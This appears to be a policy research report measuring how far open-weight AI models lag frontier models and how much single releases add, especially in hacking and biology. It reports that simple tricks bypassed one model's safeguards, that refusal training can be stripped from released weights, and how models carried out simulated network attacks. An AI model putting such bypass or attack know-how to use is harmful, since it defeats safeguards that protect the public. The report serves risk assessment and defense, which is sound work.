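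Private tests have flaws that make open-weight models look further behind than they are. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data, and a faulty setup there can lower the models' scores. OpenAI has also had access to FrontierMath, one of the "private" benchmarks. The estimate of eight to ten months may therefore be somewhat too long, but it is probably more accurate than four months for work that no public test resembles.

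### Effort, secrecy and subject

How testers set up a model also affects its score. CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower without it. AISI did not adapt its setup to the open-weight models it tested and says it probably underestimated them slightly. If users later find better setups, the lag will turn out to have been shorter than it looked.

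Unreleased models bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Companies that host their models do not always release their best ones. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results, and Raschka's rule counts only publicly available models. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in August. The measured lag is four months, but the capability had existed for seven. Defenders could use the extra three months only if the company gave them early access.

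The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives a lag of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. None of these measurements covers biology separately, so there is little basis for saying how far open-weight models lag in the field where a mistake might kill the most people.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

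In June, Dborin (2026) half-seriously predicted in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* that public models would catch up with the frontier that December. Their lag on a general index from the company Artificial Analysis had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero around December 3. But when Dborin repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks from the same company, the average lag had hardly moved, staying just under five months throughout. On the predicted day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index.

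Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind hosted models, but their task length was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for hosted models. If both rates lasted, open-weight models would take the lead in about 11 months, though this extrapolation deserves the same suspicion as the first. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but its figures are close to Epoch AI's.

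The other evidence conflicts. AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed since 2025. But the lag on both the public and the private benchmarks among the 17 was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. A single index can show a trend, but together these results support only a rough range of three to ten months that has not clearly moved in either direction.

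### A steady lag can hide a growing gap

A lag counts months, and a month of progress is not always worth the same amount. If hosted models improve at a steady rate, then

capability gap = rate of improvement × lag.

The best hosted ECI score rose from 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) to 159 in April 2026 (GPT-5.5 Pro), or 1.1 points a month. It then rose to 174 on November 9 with Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), or 2.2 points a month. A six-month lag therefore equaled about 7 points at the earlier pace and about 13 at the later one, so the gap in scores could grow even if open-weight developers fell no further behind in time. The exact rates depend on the dates chosen. Epoch AI also changed its scoring method in between, but the change moved scores by only about one point on average.

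The length of the tasks that models can handle grows exponentially, so a lag in months corresponds to a ratio of task lengths. For hosted models, this length doubles every 5.5 months. If open models lag by 4.4 months, hosted models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long, which is the figure Mozilla gives. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long.

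The gap moves in jumps. By Mozilla's count, it had narrowed to five ECI points on September 1, and Fable 5.2 alone later raised the frontier by five. In October, GLM-5.3 trailed the best hosted models by 11 points on the cybersecurity index.

If progress speeds up while the lag stays the same, defenders who can use the best hosted models have a bigger advantage over attackers who rely on open-weight ones. But they also have the same number of months to prepare for a larger rise in what attackers can do.

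### Why a lag does not measure danger

The lag between open-weight models and the frontier helps to predict when a given capability will become public, but finding out what people could do with that capability requires a separate assessment. An open-weight model two years behind the frontier can still be dangerous if hosted models became dangerous three years ago, and a lag of only one month is harmless if the frontier models are themselves harmless.

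Measuring how much damage a public model can do requires tests of its absolute ability. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in simulations run by the security firm Irregular, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. The attacks that GLM-5.3 built from Firefox's security fixes cost about $1,000 for each version of the browser, and Bogaart and colleagues add that the same approach failed against Chrome. These results suggest that GLM-5.3 can do real damage to some targets but not yet to others, whether it lags the frontier by two months or twelve.

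The lag also doesn't show who could use a capability before open models matched it. CAISI switched off the hosted models' outer layer of safeguards when it compared abilities, because refusals would have lowered their scores, but ordinary customers cannot do this. Fasano and colleagues found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in their simulated tests, while the same tricks failed against the safeguarded Claude models. A model half a year behind can therefore still be the best one available to a criminal whose requests the hosted models refuse.

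## How far one release raises publicly available capability

The lag between open-weight and hosted models describes the field as a whole, but a developer deciding whether to publish one model needs to know how much that release, by itself, would add to what the public can do. One measure is the step, the amount by which a release raises the public capability floor. Another is the time advance, how much earlier a release makes a level of capability public.

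Most open-weight releases since the start of 2025 did not raise publicly available capability, as measured by general benchmarks. Those that did typically raised it by less than two points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and another release reached the same level about two months later. For particular skills such as hacking, single releases have sometimes added much more than their ECI scores would suggest.

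### The two formulas

If a new model scores s on some test, and F is the public capability floor just before its release, then

step = the larger of 0 and (s − F)

time advance = release date of the next open-weight model that scores at least s − release date of this one.

A model that makes no step has a time advance of zero, because its level was already public.

Suppose the floor is 50. On March 1 a developer publishes a model that scores 58, and on May 1 another developer publishes one that scores 59. The first release has a step of 8 and a time advance of 61 days. If the first developer had withheld its model and nothing else had changed, the floor would have been 8 points lower for those 61 days and the same afterward.

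The size of the step is known once someone has tested the model. The time advance can only be forecast on release day, because it depends on what other developers do next.

### Every open release since January 2025

Epoch AI's May 2026 ECI table has scores for 24 open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Seven of them scored higher than every earlier open model. The baseline is DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, which scored 133.13.

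| Release | Date | ECI | Step | Time advance | Half the step matched after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 20, 2025 | 139.86 | 6.73 | 128 days | 63 days |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 28, 2025 | 142.19 | 2.33 | 58 days | 58 days |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Jul 25, 2025 | 145.81 | 3.62 | 129 days | 66 days |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dec 1, 2025 | 146.46 | 0.65 | 57 days | 57 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 27, 2026 | 148.22 | 1.76 | 70 days | 16 days |
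| GLM-5.1 | Apr 7, 2026 | 149.94 | 1.72 | 13 days | 13 days |
| Kimi K2.6 | Apr 20, 2026 | 151.60 | 1.66 | 57 days | 57 days |

No other model in Epoch AI's May table matched Kimi K2.6. A later version of the table lists the model that succeeded it, GLM-5.2, with a release date of June 16 and a score of 152.72.

The last column gives the time until another open model got at least halfway from the old record to the new one. It is included because the time advance doesn't count models that fall just short of the record. Kimi K2.5 held the record for 70 days, but MiniMax-M2.5 came within 0.8 points of it after 16. If Moonshot had withheld Kimi K2.5, the best open model would have scored 1.8 points lower for about two weeks and 0.8 points lower for the next eight weeks.

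The median step is 1.76 points and the median time advance is 58 days. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen about 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, the median step equals about six weeks of frontier progress, and DeepSeek-R1's step equals nearly six months.

The other 17 models did not raise the record. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 140.79, five points below Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which Alibaba had published 11 days earlier. Kimi K2 Thinking missed the record by 0.2 points in November 2025. The May table lists DeepSeek V4-Pro and V4-Flash, both from April 24, without scores (Epoch AI requires results on at least four benchmarks before it scores a model). V4-Pro scored 149.73 in the later table, 1.7 points below Kimi K2.6, so it did not raise the record either.

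The May table also leaves the access field for GLM-5.1 blank. Without that model, Kimi K2.6's step doubles to 3.38 and Kimi K2.5's time advance grows to 83 days. A release's step measures only what it adds to the release before it, so the step can change a lot when someone else releases a model first.

### How certain the steps are

Most of these steps are much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Kimi K2.6's confidence interval runs from 148.4 to 159.3 and GLM-5.1's from 147.6 to 157.1, but the step between them is only 1.7 points. Even DeepSeek-R1's interval (137.4 to 145.2) slightly overlaps DeepSeek-V3's (130.2 to 137.9).

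Overlapping intervals make the steps look more doubtful than they are. Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so some errors shift two models' scores by the same amount without changing the difference between them. A proper test would compare the two models within each random sample of benchmark results, as Epoch AI does when it estimates the lag, but the table does not include these comparisons.

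The later table shows roughly how much the steps can change without any change in the models, because Epoch AI added results and recalculated every score between the two versions. Kimi K2.6's step fell from 1.66 to 0.74, and GLM-5.1's rose from 1.72 to 2.29. Kimi K2 Thinking went from just below Qwen3-235B-Thinking to 1.1 points above it, which cuts the Qwen model's time advance from 129 days to at most 104. A single step of less than two points is therefore weak evidence that a release added anything. The evidence for the total increase is much stronger, since the floor rose by 18.5 points over the seven releases and the intervals at the two ends are more than ten points apart.

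The results also depend on the choice of tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts 23 models out of 324 that had beaten every earlier open model on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index by mid-June 2026. DeepSeek V4-Pro is one of them, although it made no step on the ECI. DeepSeek-R1 does worse on the index than on the ECI. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the best open model a year earlier was the March 2025 update of DeepSeek-V3. That update must have scored at least as high as R1, so R1's time advance on the index was at most 63 days.

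V4-Pro also did badly in an evaluation by CAISI. Interconnects AI attributes the difference from other rankings mainly to three of CAISI's nine benchmarks, one of which CAISI ran only in part and extrapolated. Yet on one of those three, the private programming test PortBench, CAISI later gave V4-Pro 43.8 percent and the newer GLM-5.2 41.7 percent, a difference within the margins of error of around five points. GLM-5.2 set a record on the ECI, but its PortBench score is no evidence that it raised publicly available capability in rewriting programs.

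### DeepSeek-R1, a large step

DeepSeek-R1 raised publicly available capability more than any other release in Epoch AI's table, which goes back to Meta's first Llama models in February 2023. The next largest increase was 3.8 points, from Llama 2 in July 2023.

When R1 came out, the only hosted model that scored higher was OpenAI's o1, which scored 142.83 and had been generally available for 34 days. The gap between o1 and the best open model had been 9.7 points, and R1 closed 69 percent of it. In April 2026, Kimi K2.6 closed about a fifth of the gap between the best hosted and open models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro widened it again three days later.

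DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3 with little extra computation. It used reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards correct answers, to make the model reason at length before replying. Epoch AI described R1 as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. It estimates that training compute was 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3 and 3.5 × 10²⁴ for R1, a difference of about 6 percent, so a threshold based on training compute would barely have distinguished the two models.

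How much time R1 gained for the public depends on what counts as a replacement:

- After 99 days, Alibaba published a Qwen3 model that scored 139.73, just 0.13 points below R1. In practice that is a match.
- After 128 days, DeepSeek's own update of R1 exceeded the original score. A DeepSeek that had withheld R1 might have withheld the update too.
- After 173 days, Moonshot published Kimi K2, the first model from another developer with a higher score than R1.

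So R1 brought its level forward by somewhere between three and six months, which is long by the standards of the table.

But R1 added less to some practical skills than its ECI step suggests. In December 2025 CAISI published scores for several open models on the same tests. The table below sets them beside the ECI steps, with all test scores in percent:

| Measure | DeepSeek-R1 (Jan 2025) | R1-0528 (May) | gpt-oss (Aug) | Kimi K2 Thinking (Nov) |
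|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI step, in points | 6.73 | 2.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 16.7 | 35.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known flaws) | 26.7 | 36.0 | 42.2 | 50.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 25.4 | 44.6 | 42.6 | 56.2 |
| GPQA (graduate science questions) | 72.6 | 81.3 | 71.2 | 83.8 |

R1's update in May made a third as large a step on the ECI, but it doubled the Cybench score. gpt-oss did not raise the open-model ECI record and did slightly worse than R1 on science questions, yet it beat the best earlier open model in CAISI's comparison by 14 points on Cybench. Kimi K2 Thinking, released three months later, did not match that Cybench score. CAISI did not include Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which held the ECI record when gpt-oss came out, so gpt-oss's actual lead in hacking over earlier open models may have been less than 14 points.

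OpenAI's comparison before the release showed that gpt-oss added almost nothing to publicly available capability in biology. Both results can be right, because the level already available differs by field, and a general index can miss an increase in a dangerous field.

### Kimi K3's step in hacking

Moonshot's Kimi K3 offers a better test, because British and American government testers compared it directly with GLM-5.2, which UK AISI had found to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Moonshot opened hosted access to K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The testers released their results on July 23 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

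The first test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch for the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The model earns credit for each level of control the attack achieves, from triggering a crash up to running any code the attacker chooses.

K3 scored 32 percent, 8 percentage points higher than GLM-5.2's 24 percent. The size of that gain is uncertain by at least a few points, because GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4 percent in a separate CAISI report two weeks earlier. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent in that earlier report. If Mythos Preview represents the frontier, K3 closed about a quarter of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the frontier.

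K3 added nothing on the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code, which would let an attacker take over the target. It failed to do this on all 41 flaws, while the most capable models succeeded on an average of 20.

The second test was the simulated corporate network that AISI had already used on GLM-5.2, with the same 32-step attack and the same limits. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable US models reached 28.5. The share of the gap that K3 closed is

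(17 − 11) / (28.5 − 11) = 6 / 17.5, or about 34 percent.

K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, which raised its average noticeably. The other nine runs averaged about step 15.3, which would have closed a quarter of the gap. The two best hosted models completed the attack in six and seven runs out of ten.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone tells it to and gives it a way in. They called the assessment preliminary. K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network is easier to attack than most real ones, partly because its builders deliberately left a route through it.

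K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks in either test. An ordinary user could therefore get roughly the performance the testers measured, even before the weights came out.

K3's release probably made its level of hacking capability publicly available only slightly sooner than it would have been otherwise. By mid-October, less than three months after K3's weights were due to be released, GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

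### When a small step makes a new task possible

K3's one complete run is arguably a more important result than its average of 17 steps, because an intruder who stalls halfway may gain nothing. The four public models that had finished the attack in earlier tests were all hosted. K3, which anyone would soon be able to download, could also finish it, at least occasionally.

One success in ten runs leaves the true success rate very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.3 to 45 percent. But software can easily try again. If the true rate is 10 percent, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65 percent chance of at least one success. The odds would be worse against a real network, since a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

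Long tasks tend to produce thresholds like this. Suppose an attack has 32 equally hard stages, and one failure ends it. A model that gets through each stage 90 percent of the time completes about 3 percent of its attacks (0.9³²). At 95 percent per stage, it completes about 19 percent, nearly six times as many.

K3 gained 8 points on ExploitBench without once achieving code execution, and the next model might achieve it with a smaller gain. This is a good reason for evaluators to choose, before a release, the tasks that worry them and to report how often the model completes them along with its score. It is also a reason to distrust the argument that a model is safe to publish because it scores only slightly higher than the last one.

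### Releases that depend on each other

The time advance assumes that other developers would have published the same models on the same days without this release. That is plausible for two companies that train separately and release two weeks apart, but wrong when the later model was built using the earlier one.

Stability AI's Stable Beluga 2, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2, came out two days after Llama 2 in July 2023 and scored 3.2 points higher on the ECI. The formula therefore gives Llama 2 a time advance of two days, even though without Meta's release Stable Beluga 2 would not have existed and the public would have waited much longer for either score.

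DeepSeek-R1 had similar effects. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and published them with R1. Other developers could also distil R1, or copy its method, which DeepSeek described in a paper. If R1 sped up the models that later replaced it, its time advance was longer than the gap between their release dates. But some of that gain came from the paper, so withholding only the weights would not have prevented it.

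A company can build on its own earlier models without releasing them. DeepSeek developed V3.2 by training V3 further, and Epoch AI estimates that this added 13 ECI points for about a quarter more computation. Withholding V3 would have kept it from outsiders without slowing DeepSeek's own work.

Competition can instead make the formula overstate the time advance. A developer with a strong model ready may publish it sooner if a rival's release leaves an opening, or hold it back if a better one has just appeared. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the release, so the figures in the table are best treated as rough estimates.

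### Licence, size, price and ease of use

Both formulas treat a level of capability as public once the weights are available, however many people use them, but use varies widely. According to CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10 percent as many Hugging Face downloads a month after its release as DeepSeek-R1 had at the same point, and less than 5 percent as many as gpt-oss. By these figures, gpt-oss had more than twice as many downloads in its first month as R1, even though R1 had the largest ECI step and gpt-oss had none.

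Size probably explains part of this. Kimi K2 Thinking has about a trillion weights, while the two gpt-oss models have about 120 billion and 20 billion. Most record holders are now very large. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Kimi K2.6 at 1 trillion weights and DeepSeek V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion. A much smaller model can bring an existing ability to people who could not run the record holder, even if it does not raise the public floor. To capture this, an assessor could calculate a separate floor for each kind of machine, counting only the models that run on it.

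Price matters most when people need many attempts. If a new model succeeds 10 percent of the time, as K3 does on the simulated network, and costs a tenth as much to run as an equally capable older model, its user can make ten attempts for the price of one on the older model. The chance of at least one success on the same budget rises from 10 percent to 65 percent, even though the step in capability is zero.

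Licences affect honest users more than dishonest ones. Epoch AI classifies Kimi K2 Thinking as restricted in its use and Kimi K2.5 as unrestricted. That difference may decide whether a hospital or a start-up adopts the model, but a criminal will ignore it. Loosening a licence therefore adds more to the benefits of a release than to its risks, while making a model smaller or cheaper adds to both.

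### Withholding one model or many

Together, the seven developers' decisions in the table raised the floor by 18.5 points, although each looks minor on its own, except perhaps the decision to publish R1. For example, if Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.1, the floor would have reached the same level 13 days later.

Removing a group of releases from the table all at once shows their combined effect. Without Moonshot's models, the floor in late April 2026 would have been 149.94 instead of 151.60, because GLM-5.1 was nearly as good. Without any Chinese models, it would have been 140.79, the score of gpt-oss-120b. That 10.8-point drop equals about nine months of frontier progress.

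In that second case, gpt-oss would also have raised the best open score by 7.6 points, more than R1 did, because the best earlier open model from outside China scored only 133.18. The calculation exaggerates the loss somewhat, because Google's Gemma 4, an open-weight model from April 2026, has no ECI score, and because American and European companies might have published more if Chinese companies had published less.

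## Whether released models gain capability later, and whether some can be left out

These steps all come from tests of a model at or near its release. The weights stay available afterwards and people keep finding ways to get more out of them, so a release-day score can understate the capability the developer has made public. A developer can try to prevent this by building a model that never learns a dangerous subject and is hard to teach that subject later. How well this works depends heavily on the subject.

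### What people can add to the same weights

Anyone who has the weights can train the model further, connect it to tools such as a web browser, or let it reason for longer and attempt a problem many times. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early estimate of how much such additions improve a model. They converted each improvement in published results into a "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. For example, if a new technique raises a model's score from 40 to 50, and reaching 50 without it would have taken five times the training compute, the gain is 5.

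| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking it to reason step by step | over 9 | none | 10 times |
| Training a second model to pick the best of 100 answers | over 26 | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training it on a stronger model's explanations | about 10 | about 2.5% | unchanged |

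Most of the surveyed techniques improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Any extra training typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training run. Some techniques made each answer far more expensive, but that hardly matters to someone who needs only a few answers.

These estimates are probably too high. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and researchers tend to report the tests on which their method does well. Many gains are also narrow. For example, a calculator improves a model's arithmetic but not much else. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the gains do not multiply, so two techniques that each give a tenfold gain would give less than a hundredfold gain together. Developers have also adopted many of these techniques since 2023. A model released today has usually learned to reason at length and use tools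 before anyone outside the company evaluates it, so less potential gain remains.

### The same base model, two months apart

Z.ai showed in the summer of 2026 that a released model can still gain a lot of capability from further post-training. It released GLM-5.2 in June and announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), the two share a base model (the weights after pre-training), and "every gain comes from post-training".

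| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym (attacks completed out of 869, six-hour limit) | 39 | 130 |
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2% | 66.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions, with tools) | 54.7% | 62.5% |

The 30-point rise on ExploitBench is almost four times Kimi K3's 8-point lead over GLM-5.2 on the same test in July. GLM-5.2's score in June gave little reason to expect that a model built on the same base could score more than twice as high by August.

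Z.ai published these figures itself, and its notes on ExploitBench describe the test setup only for GLM-5.3, so a better setup may explain part of the rise. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because government testers scored GLM-5.2 no higher than Z.ai did, and outside testers later found GLM-5.3 strong at building complete attacks. The coding gains also have some independent support. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second and GLM-5.2 fifth on FrontierSWE, a test built on difficult software projects.

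Z.ai calls the hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. But Axios reported that Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice in controlled environments, so the company was deliberately developing this kind of ability.

Z.ai did this with its own data, chips and staff, and it would have had the base model even if it had not published GLM-5.2. The comparison therefore shows how much a leading developer could improve those weights, but not how much of the improvement others could have achieved after downloading GLM-5.2.

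### How far outsiders could go

Tse and colleagues sort the people who might alter a released model into four groups. Ordinary users rely on published tools and do not touch the weights. Skilled developers can do light retraining on a single machine, and professional teams can retrain the whole model. The best-resourced group has data, expertise and chips comparable to a model developer's. Tse and colleagues would judge an open-weight model by what this last group could make it do, because once such a group publishes its version, anyone can download it.

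Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure how much capability an attacker could add to it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who had technical expertise, at least a million dollars for computing and OpenAI's own training methods, but who could not build such a model from scratch. Anyone with an open model's weights can remove its trained refusals, so the researchers worked on versions that no longer refused. They trained one version to do as well as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another to do as well as possible at hacking, using 264 competition puzzles.

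Their main comparison was with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger. A model reaches "High" in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The biology version improved substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it could use a browser. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On outside tests run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 on average and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1-0528 with a browser. It was still much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

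The hacking version barely improved. Its gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and in simulated networks every model, including o3, failed every attempt without hints. Training gpt-oss on successful solutions from a precursor of o3 did not help either. Wallace and colleagues attributed most failures to weak general skills. The model misjudged time limits, used its tools badly and abandoned promising approaches too soon.

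The model would need an estimated 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine could make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network would probably set off alarms first.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even this training had not brought the model to the High level in either field, and OpenAI published the weights.

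The test was unusually demanding, and it is good evidence that gpt-oss had no large reserve of dangerous ability that the methods of 2025 could bring out. It is weaker evidence about later methods and models. Wallace and colleagues had little training data, simple tools, and no examples of previously unknown real-world flaws. They also did not give the other open-weight models the same treatment, so they probably underestimated those models and overstated what gpt-oss would add.

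GLM-5.3 got better at hacking and ordinary software work at the same time. This fits the finding that a lack of general skill was holding gpt-oss back, so GLM-5.3 need not contradict the hacking result. If general skill is the limit, an outsider who wants a much better hacking model has to make the whole model more capable, which takes far more work than training it in hacking alone. A rival AI company or a government could do that, but a criminal gang probably could not, at least in 2026.

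The versions of GLM-5.3 that people had published by early September point to the same conclusion. The model's Hugging Face page then listed 37 compressed versions and only three that someone had trained further. But the weights had been out for little more than a week, and an attacker would have no reason to publish an improved copy.

### Measuring a release by its training compute

Some people would measure what a release makes public by the model's training compute and how well it predicts ordinary text, rather than by its test scores. They reason that a release cannot be undone, while methods for drawing ability out of a model keep improving. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, before any open-weight model had learned to reason at length. By February 2025, they argue, anyone could cheaply train it to do so with about a thousand worked examples. No test in July 2024 would have shown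 this, but the size of the training run would have given at least some indication of it.

Which DeepSeek release looks most important depends on the measure. R1 brought the largest increase on the ECI, but nearly all of the increase in training compute had come a month earlier with DeepSeek-V3. Training compute is arguably the more accurate measure here, because V3's weights already contained most of what R1 needed. R1 still made a real difference to other developers, who did not yet have DeepSeek's method.

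The main weakness of training compute as a measure is that a given amount produces a more capable model every year. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, a training run in 2026 is equivalent to one 100 times as large in 2024. An assessor could correct for this, but Epoch AI's range of twofold to fiftyfold puts the two-year correction anywhere from a factor of 4 to a factor of 2,500. Distillation also gives a model abilities that its own training compute does not reflect. The measure does not distinguish between subjects either, and two models with identical training compute can differ greatly in what they know about viruses if one developer removed that material from the training data.

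Davidson and colleagues would keep test scores but treat them as a lower bound on a model's capability. They recommend testing a model with the best additions available and then leaving a safety buffer, so that restrictions begin before the model reaches the level of concern. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy as an example. Under that policy, a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10 percent of its attempts, and it reached a danger threshold if it passed half the tasks.

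Choosing the size of the buffer is difficult. Suppose a regulator had decided that a model scoring 50 percent on ExploitBench was too dangerous to publish. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 percent, so to block it because of what its base model could become, the regulator would have needed a buffer of more than 25 points, which is larger than the model's score. A rule that strict would also block many models that nobody ever improves. Hosted models need a smaller buffer because their developers can still restrict access after noticing a dangerous new technique.

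For an open release, training compute is probably most useful for deciding which models need the hardest testing. If two models get the same low score, the one trained with more compute deserves more suspicion, because later post-training may bring out more capability in it.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but doesn't remove that knowledge. Researchers have also tried to make models forget dangerous material after pre-training, but others could usually restore it with a few hundred or fewer steps of further training (rounds of adjustments to the weights). In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would be harder to alter if it had never seen the material.

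They filtered the training text in two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms from a list drawn up from about 24,000 papers on sensitive biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90 percent of the total, went straight into the training data.
2. A small language model, trained on labeled examples, read the rest and judged whether each document was really about the sensitive subject. This let ordinary biology back in.

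In the strictest version, they skipped the second stage and discarded everything the word list flagged, about 8 percent of the documents used in the main part of training. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. They tested the models on biology questions that are fairly harmless in themselves but stand in for dangerous knowledge. Answers to multiple-choice questions like these are easy to guess (picking the longest one was right 46 percent of the time), so the researchers removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

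The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as the best earlier defenses withstood. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid the earlier defenses but did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

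O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not much in absolute terms. It is about 0.05 percent of the models' original training data, and anyone equipped to train on that much could train on more. They think the real obstacle would be finding good training text. The fairly harmless dataset they used and its test questions cost their makers more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

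Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given each paper's abstract. Adding a post-training defense that disrupts how a model processes such material stopped this, but no combination of defenses they tried also held up against further training.

This failure matters less if an attacker can find the crucial document with a search engine and read it without a model's help. A capable model may still help by explaining the document and working out why an attacker's experiment failed. The small models tested here could do neither, so their results provide little evidence about how much a frontier model could do if given the right papers.

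OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that partial filtering achieves little. The company cut several biology datasets by about half before training the model. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without that cut, and found no substantial difference in biology. This does not conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, because a model that sees half the papers on a subject can still learn most of what they have in common.

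### Knowledge in removable parts

Filtering also takes knowledge away from legitimate researchers, and a developer who wants versions with and without virology has to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes adding a small module to each layer of the network for every sensitive subject. Training on virology papers then mostly adjusts the virology modules, with little or no change to the rest of the network. Deleting those modules afterwards removes most of the virology knowledge. A developer could publish the weights without them and offer the complete model to vetted laboratories as a hosted service.

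They tested this on a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialized code. Removing a module worked nearly as well as never training on the material, and the removal was hard to undo with further training. When they stripped the labels from half the training data, the method isolated sensitive knowledge better than filtering did, because a filter lets unlabeled documents through.

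The largest model they trained had 5 billion weights, compared with 753 billion for GLM-5.3. Over the sizes they tested, removal worked better in larger models when each was compared with an ordinary model of the same size. However, the larger models still knew more about the removed subject than the smaller ones.

Roland and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, call the research preliminary and say the company has not applied it to its production models. They have not yet worked out how to train such a model to follow instructions, which any useful release would require. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, Dario Amodei called the approach promising but said testing should determine whether it makes a release safe.

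### Why biology is easier to leave out than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. The details of how a particular virus behaves are one example. Researchers discovered them in a laboratory, relatively few papers report them, and they are hard for a model to work out without training on those papers. Filtering has done much less to prevent toxic language or compliance with harmful requests, because these do not depend on any particular set of facts.

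Hacking skill is harder to leave out of a model, because finding a flaw in a program takes mostly the same knowledge as writing or repairing one. That knowledge is spread through programming manuals, public code and discussions of bugs. A developer could remove texts that are explicitly about attacks, but removing the underlying skill would mean giving up the coding ability that customers pay for. It would also hurt defenders. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* notes that the same cybersecurity knowledge can help someone patch a vulnerability or exploit it.

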